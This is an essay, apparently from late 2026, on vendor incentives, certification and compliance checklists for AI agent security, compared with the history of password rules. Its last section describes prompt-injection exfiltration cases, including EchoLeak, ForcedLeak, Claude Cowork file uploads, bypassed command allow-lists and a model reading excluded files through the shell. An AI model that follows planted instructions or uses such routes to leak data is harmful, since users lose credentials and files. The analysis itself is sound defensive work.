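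Part of this division makes sense, because only the customer knows which documents are confidential and who should receive them. But the vendor knows, or could find out, whether its chat window loads images from arbitrary addresses. A rule that makes users responsible for that kind of fault gives the job to the people least likely to do it. In November 2025, Google listed data theft through prompt injection as a known issue in its coding tool Antigravity, which made reports of it ineligible for a bounty while Google worked on a fix. Google was open about the problem, but its users carried the risk in the meantime.

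Meta has suggested having each MCP tool declare which of the Rule of Two's properties it has, so that software can allow an action, refuse it or ask for approval. This would be a real improvement on expecting users to count the properties themselves. But the declarations would presumably come from the tools' developers, who want people to install their tools and so have a reason to declare as few properties as possible.

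### AIUC-1: a standard, an audit and an insurance policy

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched in July 2025 with $15 million from investors, including Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann. It offers a standard for agents called AIUC-1, audits against that standard, and insurance for harm caused by certified agents. Its chief executive, Rune Kvist, expects safer agents to get better insurance terms, as cars with airbags do (Goldman, 2025, *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?*). Better terms would give vendors a financial reason to reduce risk.

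Kvist cites UL, a laboratory that grew out of the insurance industry and tests electrical appliances, as one precedent. Grigg had used UL to argue the opposite, that a standard test works for a toaster but not against attackers, who study the test and look for a way round it. AIUC tries to address this by retesting certified agents every quarter.

In an outside assessment, *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, security executive Lenny Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when agencies took payment from the companies they rated and the ratings became inflated. AIUC writes the standard, carries out the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. It also accredits the auditors, who collect the remaining evidence and write the reports. The company seeking a certificate chooses its own auditor and decides which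 agent to submit, and AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent".

AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money if certified agents failed. This is a good answer to the extent that AIUC pays the claims. Goldman reports that AIUC works with insurance partners. If a partner pays most of the claims while AIUC earns a fee for each policy, certifying an agent carelessly would cost AIUC much less.

AIUC has also tried to influence regulators. Its *Response to Consultation*, addressed to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, recommended that qualified outsiders assess a bank's AI systems when the bank lacks the skill or independence to do so itself. AIUC sells roughly this service, and it used AIUC-1's control numbers in a worked example. However, it also wrote that the requirements need not prescribe any particular certification framework.

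The controls in that example are sensible. Software must restrict which tools an agent can call, cap its transactions and log its actions, and a tester then attempts actions that the agent should refuse. AIUC also told the Board that testing a model alone can't show whether a deployed agent is under control, and that an agent should be reassessed when it gets a new tool or permission. A buyer could fairly hold an AIUC-1 certificate to the same standard. Zeltser advises buyers to ask which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered, and to request evidence from the latest quarterly test.

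Companies already use the certificate as a selling point. ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents, used it to get insurance, and a co-founder said it would help companies deploy the agents "with confidence", according to Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, lets companies add the certificate to their entries in its public registry.

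### What a limit and a detector earn

Large security companies spent much of 2025 buying start-ups that protect AI systems. Forrester's *Securing AI's M&A Feeding Frenzy Is On* lists these deals among others:

| Buyer | Start-up | Price | Purpose, as Forrester describes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palo Alto Networks | Protect AI | $650 million | Launch an AI security product |
| Cato Networks | Aim Security | $300–350 million | AI governance |
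| Check Point | Lakera | about $300 million | Runtime guardrails for models and agents |
| CrowdStrike | Pangea | $260 million | AI detection and response |
| SentinelOne | Prompt Security | about $250 million | Monitoring the use of generative AI |
| F5 | CalypsoAI | $180 million | Defences around the running model |

These six deals total nearly $2 billion, but some of the prices are estimates. Software Strategies Blog (2026) puts the price of Protect AI at about $500 million, $150 million less than Forrester does. The buying continued in 2026, and *Cybersecurity M&A Targets AI Agents and Browser Security* (Curry, 2026) describes it as a race for tools and talent.

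AI developers were also buying security startups, as Infosecurity Magazine (2026) noted. In March 2026 OpenAI agreed to acquire Promptfoo, whose software tests models and agents for weaknesses such as prompt injection. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Buying AI Security Startup Promptfoo to Safeguard Agents* (2026) reports that the companies did not disclose the terms. Investors had valued Promptfoo at $86 million in July 2025, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI to Acquire AI Security Startup Promptfoo*. OpenAI planned to build the tests into Frontier, its platform for managing agents. That should help customers find faults earlier, but a company that uses Promptfoo to compare OpenAI's agents with a rival's would be relying on a tool that OpenAI owns.

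Most of the purposes in Forrester's list involve watching what a model does and reacting to it. Detection suits a subscription business because changing attacks require constant updates, which give customers a reason to keep paying. An outside company can place a detector in front of somebody else's agent without rebuilding it. The agent also keeps all its features, which pleases the company that sells it.

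A structural limit is harder to charge for, because customers have little reason to keep paying once, for example, their mail server refuses outside recipients. The company that runs the platform can often add such a limit more easily than anyone else, and may offer it for free, as OpenAI does with Lockdown Mode. That company may also lose some usage, because the limit blocks some of what the agent can do.

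Some vendors do make money from limits. Palo Alto Networks also bought CyberArk, which sells software that controls who can use powerful accounts, for about $25 billion, according to Software Strategies Blog. That is about forty times what Forrester says it paid for Protect AI. CyberArk's business covers employees and ordinary programs as well as agents, so the price doesn't measure demand for agent security. But it does show that companies will pay heavily for least privilege when it takes continuing work to manage.

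Buyers can also check a limit more easily than a detector. An administrator can test whether an agent can email outsiders by telling it to try. The test shows whether that route is blocked, though it may miss others. A vendor's claim that its detector stops 99% of attacks depends on which attacks the vendor tried. In Grigg's terms, a simple limit is close to an ordinary good and a detector is much closer to a silver bullet, so a seller's enthusiasm for detectors deserves more scrutiny, even if the seller is sincere.

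### Bias in vendor research

Vendors also supply much of the evidence about how dangerous attacks are. For *A tale of two cybers* (2020), Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay collected 700 public reports on targeted hacking from 2009 to 2018. Security companies had published 629 of them, and independent research centres had published the other 71. The researchers argued that the company reports are mainly marketing. A company can't easily prove that its protection works, so it shows its skill by analysing an ingenious attack on an important victim.

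If security companies report mainly on threats to potential customers, their reports should neglect victims who can't afford their products, such as activists and small charities. Of 629 company reports, 82 (13%) discussed a targeted threat to civil society, and only 22 made it their main subject (quoted in SecureWorld, 2020). Most reports from independent centres focused on such threats, according to iGuRu (2020).

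The comparison shows that someone who reads only company reports will get a very different picture of who is under attack, even if every report is accurate. It can't show what share of attacks hit civil society, because the independent centres have specialities too. Deibert directs one of them, the Citizen Lab, which is known for investigating spyware used against dissidents.

Similar incentives affect research on agents. Security companies found several of the flaws on Willison's list, and finding a flaw in a famous product is good publicity. Invariant Labs published its GitHub finding in May 2025, and Snyk, which sells security tools to developers, bought the company that year. Others can reproduce a flaw, so the finder's motive doesn't make it less real. But a list of such flaws is a poor guide to how often criminals exploit them, or to the risks of the ordinary agents that most companies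 run.

A large estimate of financial losses can rest on very little information, as Florêncio and Herley (2011) showed in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys*. If a survey of 1,000 people represents a population of 200 million, each dollar of reported loss adds $200,000 to the national estimate. One person who claims to have lost $50,000 therefore adds $10 billion.

Large errors in such surveys push the total up, because a victim can exaggerate a loss without limit but nobody can report losing less than nothing. The problem is worse because few people are victims, so a few answers can determine the estimate. In one survey of 4,000 people, the estimate for phishing was based on about three of them. In a US government survey of identity theft, the analysts threw out two implausible answers that would have added $37.3 billion and roughly tripled the result.

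That example is a government survey, so commercial interest can't be the whole explanation. But a seller doesn't need to invent figures when it can choose the most alarming of several honest but unreliable ones. Florêncio and Herley advise readers to ignore any survey that hides its method, and any estimate that gives the average loss without the median or some other sign of how concentrated the losses are. A 2007 phishing survey by the research company Gartner found an average loss of $857 but a median of $200, which means a few large claims made up most of the total.

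Insurers depend on the same figures. Florêncio and Herley quote an executive at the insurer Chubb, who said in 2010 that the industry had "no expected loss data and no financial impact data" on computer security. Insurers of AI agents today have an even shorter record to work from. AIUC's plan to charge less for safer agents is good, but it needs claims data that will take years to accumulate.

### What vendors know and what they have given up

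Excluding vendors from writing the rules would make the rules worse. A company that runs millions of agent sessions can see attempted attacks, blocked tool calls and near misses that outsiders never hear about. Website operators also knew things about passwords that outsiders didn't, and the password composition rule was worse because they didn't share what they knew.

Some vendors have also restricted their own products. Claude's web-fetching tool could open only addresses that the user had typed, that a search had returned, or that appeared in a page it had already fetched. Paul's attack used links in fetched pages, and Anthropic stopped the tool from opening them, which made it safer but less capable. Willison reports that Salesforce introduced a mechanism to stop its agent from producing links to untrusted sites after researchers found a leak. OpenAI tells its corporate customers that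 "instructions alone are a weak defense" and that a coding agent should be able to propose a fix but not merge it, although customers might well pay for an agent that did both. Florêncio and Herley, who challenged the industry's loss figures, worked for Microsoft.

Fear of bad publicity gives vendors a reason to prevent breaches, but also to hide those that happen. Grigg thought a California law had begun to change this by making companies notify people whose personal data they had lost. In 2005 the data broker ChoicePoint disclosed a breach, its share price fell, and a wave of similar disclosures followed within the month. AIUC has asked the Financial Stability Board to encourage a common way of classifying AI incidents and near misses. This would benefit AIUC as an insurer, along with everyone else who needs to know which rules work.

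### Signs of a self-serving rule

A useful first question is whether a developer can follow the rule without paying its author. A developer can satisfy the Rule of Two by removing a tool from the agent. A company has to go through AIUC's process to get an AIUC-1 certificate, but anyone can read the standard and copy its controls, so the advice may be useful even if the certificate isn't worth buying.

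A rule is more credible if it goes against its author's interests. Lockdown Mode is an example, because OpenAI lists the features of its own product that a cautious user should do without. Readers have reason to be suspicious of a guide that recommends another purchase for every risk and never suggests switching anything off.

Independence from vendors is useful but easy to overrate. Willison sells no agent or filter, but he does sell a monthly briefing on language models and admits to being "a total opportunist" about coining terms, so he has an interest in making his rules memorable. That interest is harmless as long as readers can check the reasoning, as they can with the trifecta.

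When a rule is based on measurements, the reader needs to know who chose the attacks, whether the attackers could adapt, and who paid for the tests. In August 2026 Anthropic defended letting Claude Code approve most of its own actions by default. It cited a study of human reviewers and an injection test it had commissioned. Willison found the comparison with human reviewers convincing but wanted more independent confirmation of the injection results. This response seems right, because the evidence is good but comes from a company with an interest in the result.

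A vendor may also control when its own restriction ends. OpenAI puts an "Elevated Risk" label on certain features, such as internet access for Codex, and says it will remove the label once it determines that its safeguards are good enough for general use. Meta's expiry clause doesn't specify who decides. Both companies will be under pressure to end the restrictions early, because they limit products the companies want people to use. The companies could make the decision more credible by publishing in advance the failure rate they would accept and letting an outside tester measure the actual rate.

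## How advice becomes a requirement

As of late 2026, no law or mandatory public standard appears to contain the lethal trifecta or the Rule of Two, so most companies are free to ignore both. Other security advice has moved from guidelines to auditors' checklists, and then into contracts and software settings, usually losing some of its original conditions. Password rules are the clearest example because researchers have studied them at nearly every stage. The agent rules could lose more of theirs, since they depend on careful definitions and on limits such as a single session.

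### From a guideline to a default setting

Burr and colleagues offered composition rules as one of several ways to keep an attacker's chance of guessing a password below a stated limit. A checklist needs simpler items that a reader can mark as done or not done. One such item, in the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), known as PCI DSS, requires organisations that store, process or transmit card data to use passwords that have at least twelve characters and "contain both numeric and alphabetic characters". An administrator can learn from this item which characters to require, but not how much protection they provide.

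An auditor then needs evidence that the organisation complies. Under PCI DSS, the auditor checks this item by examining the system's configuration settings, which is quick and leaves little room for dispute. But the item's stated objective is to prevent attackers from finding a password by brute force, and the settings would look the same if every employee had chosen "Password1234". Auditors tend to lose sight of the rule's purpose at this stage because they check whatever is easiest to observe.

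Contracts and laws add financial consequences to security advice. PCI DSS began in 2004 as a programme led by Visa, and five card companies formed the Council to run it two years later. An organisation that fails to comply can face fines of $5,000 to $100,000 a month. Legislators can also give voluntary guidance legal weight. *NIST's Software UnStandards* (Choi, 2025) describes a 2018 Ohio law that protects businesses from liability for data breaches if they have adopted suitable controls, such as NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. Businesses don't have to use the framework, but those that prefer another measure have to consider whether they would lose that protection.

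Insurers' questionnaires reduce a security measure to a few words and a box to tick. In 2022 the insurer Travelers asked a federal court to cancel a cyber policy it had sold to an electronics manufacturer, International Control Services. Travelers alleged that the company had claimed to use multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity as well as a password, but had protected only its firewall this way. The two sides later agreed to void the policy. A short form can easily omit where a measure must apply, and the customer may discover this only after an attack.

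In the last step, the advice becomes a software default, which people can follow without knowing it began as advice. For *Investigating the Password Policy Practices of Website Administrators*, Sahin, Al Roomi and colleagues interviewed eleven American web administrators in 2021 and 2022. Three said their password composition rules followed their software's defaults. One had software that required a lowercase letter, an uppercase letter, a digit and a symbol.

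Seven of the eleven administrators still made passwords expire, years after NIST had advised against it. Six of those seven took a 90-day period from existing standards, such as outdated NIST guidance. If they meant the guideline Burr co-wrote, it never contained a 90-day rule. Another administrator gave the least sensitive clients a simple length requirement, close to NIST's current advice. Clients with outside compliance obligations got a composition rule as well, so the clients who most needed security got the older advice.

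Interviews with eleven people can't show how common any of this is, but they do show that defaults can spread good advice too. Two administrators said they would have turned on more checks for weak passwords if their software had already supported them.

### How PCI DSS kept its password rules

NIST advised against composition rules and scheduled password changes in 2017, but PCI DSS still contains both. Its minimum password length rose from seven characters to twelve on 31 March 2025, when the twelve-character rule changed from a "best practice" to a requirement. Its rule that passwords must mix letters and digits applies even when users also need a second factor to log in.

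Scheduled password changes have a narrower scope. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Goodbye PCI DSS 3.2.1, Hello PCI DSS 4.0* explains that the 90-day rule carried over from the previous version for systems without multi-factor authentication. Even for those systems, an organisation can instead analyse each account's security continuously and adjust its access in real time. The PCI Security Standards Council says in a published answer that a company with multi-factor login everywhere can have the rule marked "not applicable", but the assessor must record why.

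PCI DSS now also requires multi-factor authentication for all network access to the systems that hold card data, so the 90-day rule matters mainly for connected systems outside that protected area. The Council kept the rule but reduced its effect, which is a milder failure than ignoring NIST, the usual complaint about PCI DSS.

An organisation may also follow NIST's approach to passwords if it can show that the result meets the intent of PCI DSS. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Can organizations use alternative password management methods to meet PCI DSS* warns readers "not to view individual recommendations in isolation". NIST's advice to drop scheduled password changes came with other protections, and a company that took only the convenient part could end up less secure. This argument is fair, but it doesn't explain why PCI DSS requires digits while leaving one of those other protections,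 a check against a list of bad passwords, optional.

Under the exception, a company that follows NIST has to document its alternative as a compensating control and demonstrate how it deals with the risk, while a company that follows the old rule only has to show the assessor a setting. Even an administrator who agrees with NIST may require a digit to avoid the paperwork.

PCI DSS preserves more of its reasoning than most checklists do. Each requirement comes with an objective, notes on where the rule applies, and guidance about its purpose. For scheduled password changes, the objective is to stop anyone from using a stolen password indefinitely, which is close to the reason Brand and Makey gave in 1985. The PCI Security Standards Council asked for comments on the current version between 3 June and 20 July 2026, according to its *Request for Comments (RFC) Instructions* (2026), so the password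 rules could still change.

### Which websites were strictest

If organisations chose password rules according to their risks, the strictest rules should protect the most valuable or most attacked accounts. Florêncio and Herley (2010), in *Where Do Security Policies Come From?*, looked for this pattern at 75 websites. They scored each site by the weakest password it would accept:

strength = N × log₂ C

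Here *N* is the minimum length and *C* is the number of characters available under the site's minimum rule. A site that accepts six digits scores 6 × log₂ 10 = 19.9 bits. One that requires eight characters with upper-case letters, lower-case letters and digits scores 8 × log₂ 62 = 47.6 bits. The formula treats passwords as random, which they aren't, but it roughly measures how much a site requires of its users.

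| Type of site | Median strength (bits) |
|---|---|
| Highest-traffic sites | 19.9 |
| Banks and brokerages | 31.0 |
| Large universities | 44.5 |
| Government | 47.6 |

The strictness of a site's password rules did not match its risk. A 2009 count found 32,205 phishing sites targeting PayPal, more than any other company, yet PayPal required only about 27 bits of password strength. Fidelity, which managed $1.4 trillion, accepted six-digit passwords. The US government's jobs site required more than 52 bits.

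Commercial pressure was a better predictor of how strict a site's password policy was. The median policy strength was 19.9 bits at sites where users could easily go elsewhere and 41.5 bits where they could not. Sites that carried advertising also had a median of 19.9 bits, compared with 41.4 for those that didn't. Florêncio and Herley concluded that strict sites were better insulated from the consequences of annoying their users, not in greater danger. A university, unlike a shop, does not lose business when someone forgets a password.

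Their data can't fully separate this explanation from others. Most of the strict sites belonged to governments and universities, which differ from shops in many ways. Florêncio and Herley suggest that these institutions may have been under more pressure to follow guidelines from NIST or the Defense Department. The two explanations are compatible, because an institution that loses nothing by annoying its users has little reason to resist a guideline.

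PCI DSS similarly applies its 90-day rule to employees but exempts consumers who look up their own card details. The distinction makes sense for security, because an employee may be able to see many people's cards. But consumers, unlike most employees, can also take their business elsewhere.

Florêncio and Herley also explain why a site rarely discovers that its rule is too strict. A site may learn from a break-in that its policy is too weak, but if there are no break-ins, it can't tell whether a much easier rule would have worked as well. An auditor may take the lack of break-ins as evidence for keeping the rule.

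### Security problems under full compliance

A strict rule might be justified if compliance made organisations secure. In *Compliance Cautions*, Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues (2020) tested this by asking what could go wrong at an organisation that followed every word of a standard and did nothing else. Six researchers went through one standard line by line, then split into groups for two more. They recorded each instruction that could leave an organisation insecure and estimated how likely and how serious the harm would be. They then asked four compliance specialists to check a sample of these findings against their own experience.

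| Standard | Protects | Controls | Problems found | Problems checked | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRS Publication 1075 | Federal tax information | 309 | 81 | 20 | 17 |
| PCI DSS 3.2 | Card data | 851 | 46 | 20 | 18 |
| NERC CIP 007-6 | The electricity grid | 79 | 21 | 9 | 1 |

The researchers found 148 problems in all. Specialists checked 49 of them, confirming 36, calling 10 plausible and rejecting 3. The sample favoured the most serious problems, so the same share might not hold for the other 99. Nearly all the confirmations came from two of the standards. The specialist on the electricity standard, who had helped to write it, judged seven of the nine problems plausible but had not seen them happen.

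Some problems came from rules that were no longer justified. The tax standard still required passwords to expire, and Stevens and colleagues concluded that this forced organisations into a worse decision than they might have made on their own. Other problems came from missing details. The tax standard included instructions for technicians to restore a backup after an attack, but not to check first whether the attacker had infected the backup too. It also required a review after any "significant change" without defining the term or assigning anyone to carry out the review.

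A few rules gave organisations a reason to avoid a useful measure. PCI DSS added checks for companies that used automated monitoring of wireless networks, so a company could avoid those checks by not using the monitoring. The electricity specialist said fines had a similar effect. The regulator could fine a company even when it reported its own violation, so a company that looked harder for faults could be fined for what it found.

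The study's main assumption makes the standards look worse than they are in practice. New York City's cybersecurity office rejected two of the tax findings because its staff already took precautions that the standard did not require. But the assumption is more realistic than it sounds, because all four specialists had seen auditors use standards as line-by-line checklists, even though NIST insists that nobody should use its compliance programmes that way.

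Stevens and colleagues also tried to get the problems fixed, but none of the three standards had a clear channel for reporting flaws. The researchers contacted the tax authority nine times in three months and received only automatic replies. They had more success with PCI DSS, because a Council member passed on their findings, and the working group had already changed one section of the next version. Software companies usually have an address for reporting flaws in their code, but the people who maintain a compulsory rule may have no such address for evidence that the rule is harmful.

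### Display and minimum standards

Sociologists have long doubted that formal rules describe what organisations do. In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt structures that outsiders regard as proper because this brings legitimacy and resources. When those structures get in the way of daily work, organisations keep them officially but do the work differently. Michael Power extended the argument to auditing in *The Audit Society* (1997). Auditors often examine an organisation's system of controls instead of its work, so organisations put their effort into being easy to audit.

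Some of the security evidence fits this account. New York's compliance team and several technicians spent about four months preparing for one tax-data audit. A payment-card assessor told Stevens and colleagues that companies often delay repairs, then assign one or two people to work on them for 30 to 40 days just before the inspection. Auditors certified Target as compliant with PCI DSS in September 2013, and attackers stole a massive amount of data from the retailer that November. This breach doesn't show that certification is useless, because certified companies might still suffer fewer breaches than uncertified ones.

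Checklists are usually defended as a minimum. Without PCI DSS, some shops might store card numbers with no protection at all, and a mediocre rule would improve on that. *Above and Beyond* (Stevens, Kokulu and colleagues, 2022) describes compliance programmes as a baseline that organisations supplement with their own measures. Florêncio and Herley's comparison can't test this defence because they looked at how strict each policy was, not how many accounts attackers broke into.

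Surgery offers better evidence because hospitals count deaths. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) reports the results of introducing a 19-item checklist at hospitals in eight cities around the world. The checklist required surgical teams to stop and confirm details such as the patient's identity and the site of the operation. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% of patients, and complications from 11.0% to 7.0%.

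Ontario later encouraged the same practice across its health system by making hospitals report publicly how often they used a checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) compared results at 101 hospitals before and after they adopted one. The death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, changes too small to distinguish from chance.

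The studies don't directly contradict each other. Haynes's hospitals started with higher complication rates and took part in a project that trained their staff. The study also had no comparison group, so other improvements may explain part of the fall. Ontario's hospitals had fewer deaths to prevent. Lucian Leape, a physician who studied medical errors, suggested in an accompanying editorial that many Ontario teams had probably not really used the list. If so, the requirement led hospitals to report compliance more reliably than it changed what teams did in the operating theatre, much as Meyer and Rowan would expect.

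The case for minimum standards therefore depends on each item and how people carry it out. A list helps if it gets someone to do something useful they would otherwise have skipped. Ontario could check this by counting deaths, but security auditors rarely have a comparable number.

### The texts on agents in late 2026

The most prominent checklist for agents is the *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (OWASP, 2025). OWASP, a non-profit community best known for its lists of common software weaknesses, released it in December 2025. OWASP said in its announcement that more than 100 people and organisations contributed, including security researchers, companies that use agents, and companies that sell AI or security products. People from NIST, the European Commission and the Alan Turing Institute sat on a review board. Their involvement gives the list authority but doesn't oblige anyone to follow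 it.

The list names ten risks, such as "Agent Goal Hijack", in which hidden instructions redirect an agent. OWASP presents the entries as a response to incidents that had already happened, which is a better basis than Burr had. According to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*, the list also introduces a principle of "least agency", which means giving an agent only the autonomy it needs for a safe, limited task. Neither the trifecta nor the Rule of Two is among the ten entries. Unlike those rules, a list of separate risks lets a reviewer deal with each entry in turn without asking which of the agent's abilities are dangerous together.

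Vendors have begun turning the list into a checklist for buyers. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 Is Here* matches functions of the company's product, Prisma AIRS, to numbered entries on the list. This helps buyers see what the product is for, but a match shows only that the company sells something intended for that risk, not how many attacks it stops.

The payment-card industry has gone a little further. The PCI Security Standards Council's *AI Principles* describes itself as "guidance only" and sorts its advice by what AI systems must, should and may do. Its only "must" is that AI systems comply with the PCI requirements that already apply. This adds no new duty but confirms that existing ones cover agents. PCI DSS already requires least privilege, so an agent that handles card data must follow it too. Least privilege is therefore the most clearly binding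 of the six rules of thumb now in circulation for agents, at least in payments.

The same document recommends that AI systems be "protected against malicious input and malformed output". It mentions prompt injection and suggests controlling the commands a system can receive and filtering what it produces. If that recommendation became an audit item as written, a company could probably satisfy it by showing that it had installed a filter, and the assessor would have no standard for how well the filter must work.

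| Text | Operative words | Does it bind anyone? | Trifecta or Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP's agentic Top 10 | "least agency" | No | Neither is an entry |
| PCI Security Standards Council's AI principles | "should not be" given access "not required for their operation" | No, but PCI DSS does | Neither |
| OpenAI's enterprise guide | "Keep authority scoped to the task" | No | Neither |
| McKerchar's advice for Sophos | "Assume breach of the LLM" | No | Both, as background |

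OpenAI's guide ends with a checklist for security chiefs, who could easily copy it into a company policy. One item calls for "an independent check" before an agent sends funds, changes records or contacts customers. Most items keep some of their context, such as advice to review an agent again when it gains new tools or data, but a policy that copied only the headings would leave that context out.

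Government texts are mostly voluntary as well. In January 2026, NIST issued a request for information that sought advice and imposed no controls. Its AI Agent Standards Initiative, which OpenAI cites, is meant to develop standards. Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published the same month, is voluntary. Joint guidance on AI from national cybersecurity agencies is advice unless a regulator adopts it or a contract includes it, and the same is true of David C's post for the British agency. Laws that require human oversight of some AI systems are binding on companies, but they don't require anyone to count an agent's properties.

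Private companies may therefore be the first to make the agent rules binding. A company can require its own developers to follow the Rule of Two, and a large customer can require the same of its suppliers. Some may already do so, since companies seldom publish such policies. AIUC-1, which links a certificate for agents to insurance, shows how an insurer could set similar requirements.

Software defaults do not yet follow the advice. McKerchar writes that most programs that run agents now offer some kind of sandbox, but that it is usually off by default. Sahin and colleagues' interviews suggest that turning it on by default would reach many people who will never read a guide. Those users would also not have to prove that they had read one.

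### The Rule of Two as an audit item

If a bank required its suppliers' agents to have no more than two of the Rule of Two's three properties, a supplier would probably receive a form with a row for each agent and a column for each property. The form would take a few minutes to fill in, but it would have no place for several of Meta's conditions.

Meta counts properties within a session, while the form describes the agent in general. An agent that makes Meta's one-way switch partway through a session would therefore get three ticks, although it never has all three properties at once. The supplier might have to abandon a reasonable design or find a way to argue for two ticks. Two agents that share files would pass easily, because the form covers each one separately.

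The exception for supervised agents would probably become a fourth column headed "human approval". The bank would learn from a tick there that somebody has to press a button, but not whether that person understands the request. The expiry clause would be the easiest condition to lose, because a supplier contract normally runs until one party reopens it.

Better evidence would help with the problem of sessions. In Ng, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract*, the proposal is to record each tool call, file change and approval in a log that an outsider can check. Each event *eᵢ* gets a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the event and the fingerprint before it:

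hᵢ = H(eᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

If someone later edits an old event, its fingerprint changes and no longer matches the ones that follow. An auditor could use such a log, rather than a form the supplier filled in, to check whether an agent had read a stranger's message before it opened private files, and whether it could still send anything afterwards.

The log can't show an event that the software never recorded, and a supplier who controls the whole log could rebuild every fingerprint unless someone else keeps a copy of the latest one. Few products are close to providing this kind of evidence. Ng and colleagues examined the public documentation of twelve agent systems and found only two that described refusing to accept a task as finished without checkable proof.

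The bank could also write a better item by borrowing PCI DSS's layout. The objective would be to prevent a stranger's text from causing a leak or a harmful change, and the notes would define a session and explain which systems count as sensitive. PCI DSS gives some requirements a starting date, as it did with twelve-character passwords. An agent rule could similarly have a review date, when the bank would have to decide whether detection had become reliable enough to drop the rule.

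## How rules about agent design fail in practice

A supplier could fill in the bank's form honestly and still deliver an agent that leaks data. The person applying a rule may misjudge one of its conditions, check tools separately when the danger comes from combining them, or check only one session when hostile text can survive into the next. The rules don't cover some harms, and sometimes a rule blocks so much useful work that people bypass it. Most of the evidence comes from researchers' demonstrations, so it shows how the rules can fail but not how often criminals exploit these failures.

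### Approved domains that let data out

Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions from a company's mail and files, can't send email. Microsoft also let Copilot's chat window load images only from approved domains, to stop image requests from carrying data out. In January 2025, researchers at the company Aim Security still got data out through a flaw now known as EchoLeak. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) explains that the approved list included a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch pages from other addresses on request. An outsider's email could make Copilot put private data into an image address that used this service, and Teams then passed the data on without the employee clicking anything.

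Microsoft fixed the flaw in May 2025 and found no sign that anyone had used it against customers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. The paper attributes the harm to a combination of hostile text, access to confidential material and "unrestricted egress", which is almost exactly the trifecta. But Copilot's egress was restricted. Anyone who had looked at the approved list without testing what each entry could do would have concluded that data could not get out.

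Salesforce made a different mistake with Agentforce, its platform for sales and service agents. Strangers could put text in front of an agent by filling in a public enquiry form. Salesforce limited the domains from which the agent's answers could load images, but one domain on the list had expired. Researchers at Noma Security registered it and received customers' contact details there, as Willison reported in September 2025. Salesforce has taken the domain back and now checks the agent's links against a list of trusted addresses, according to The Hacker News' *Salesforce Patches Critical ForcedLeak* (2025). The entry was presumably correct when Salesforce added it, so a review at launch would not have caught the problem.

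In January 2026 Anthropic released Claude Cowork, an agent for office work that runs in a virtual machine with very little network access. Cowork needs access to Anthropic's own servers to work. Two days after the launch, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed that a hostile document could make Cowork upload the user's files to the attacker's account on those servers. PromptArmor, a security company, also reported that the researcher Johann Rehberger had already found the flaw in Claude's chat product, and that Anthropic had acknowledged but not fixed it.

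Anthropic's May 2026 post *How we contain Claude across products* describes a case in which files went to somebody else's account at an approved domain. The sandbox had worked as designed, because the domain was on its allow-list. Anthropic now thinks of an allow-list entry as a "capability grant", which permits everything that anyone can do at that address. It fixed the problem with a program that lets a request through only if it carries the session's own credentials. Willison (2026) recommended the post partly for its stories of risks the company had missed.

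Lists of permitted commands can also fail. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes a software-repair assistant that could run only certain commands. Its developers had based the list on the commands it often used in benchmark tests, leaving out those they thought dangerous. Some of the permitted commands had little-known features that could run other programs, so the IBM researchers could execute whatever they liked.

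Developers misjudge the other conditions too. Google's coding tool Antigravity blocked its model from opening files that a project had excluded, which often hold passwords. In a demonstration that Willison describes, the model read such a file through the command line, where the restriction didn't apply. The tool's default list of approved domains also included a public service where anyone can create an address and read whatever is sent to it.

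A developer might believe that an agent has no access to private data when one of its tools supplies some by accident. For *What Happens Locally, Leaks Globally*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2026) scanned the code of 10,655 MCP servers and judged that 1,317 of them (12.4%) could expose credentials or personal details, for example by including them in an error message. The model receives that message as part of the tool's answer. The scan traced possible paths through the code and did not confirm that any data had leaked.

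Untrusted input can also come through the user, whom an agent normally trusts. In a February 2026 test, an Anthropic researcher tricked a colleague into pasting a prompt into Claude Code. The prompt looked like ordinary instructions but told Claude to send out private credentials. Anthropic repeated the prompt 25 times, and Claude complied 24 times. A developer who counts only web pages and incoming mail as untrusted would have missed this input and counted one property too few for the agent.

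All these cases fit the rules when the conditions are counted correctly. Willison still recommends blocking the routes by which data can leave a system, as the easiest of the three conditions to remove without making the system much less useful. The repairs mostly did this. The cases are weak evidence against the rule's logic, but good evidence that checking a system against it takes more than a minute. Microsoft, Salesforce, Google and Anthropic all employ security specialists, yet each left a route open in a list meant to close such routes. Microsoft can't have been following the trifecta by name, though, because EchoLeak became public five days before Willison's post.

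### Three safe servers and one unsafe agent

Someone can judge every condition of a rule correctly and still apply the rule to the wrong thing. This mistake is easy to make with MCP, because developers publish servers one at a time and users combine them, so someone may check each server against the rule but not the combination.

*Parasites in the Toolchain* (Zhao, Hou et al., 2025) counted how often a server supplies each part of the trifecta. The study covered 1,360 public MCP servers with 12,230 tools. A language model read the tools' descriptions and picked out 5,666 that might bring in outside text, read private data or send data out. The researchers then ran those tools, with three people checking the results. They confirmed that 1,062 tools (8.7% of all tools) on 370 servers (27.2% of all servers) did at least one of these things.

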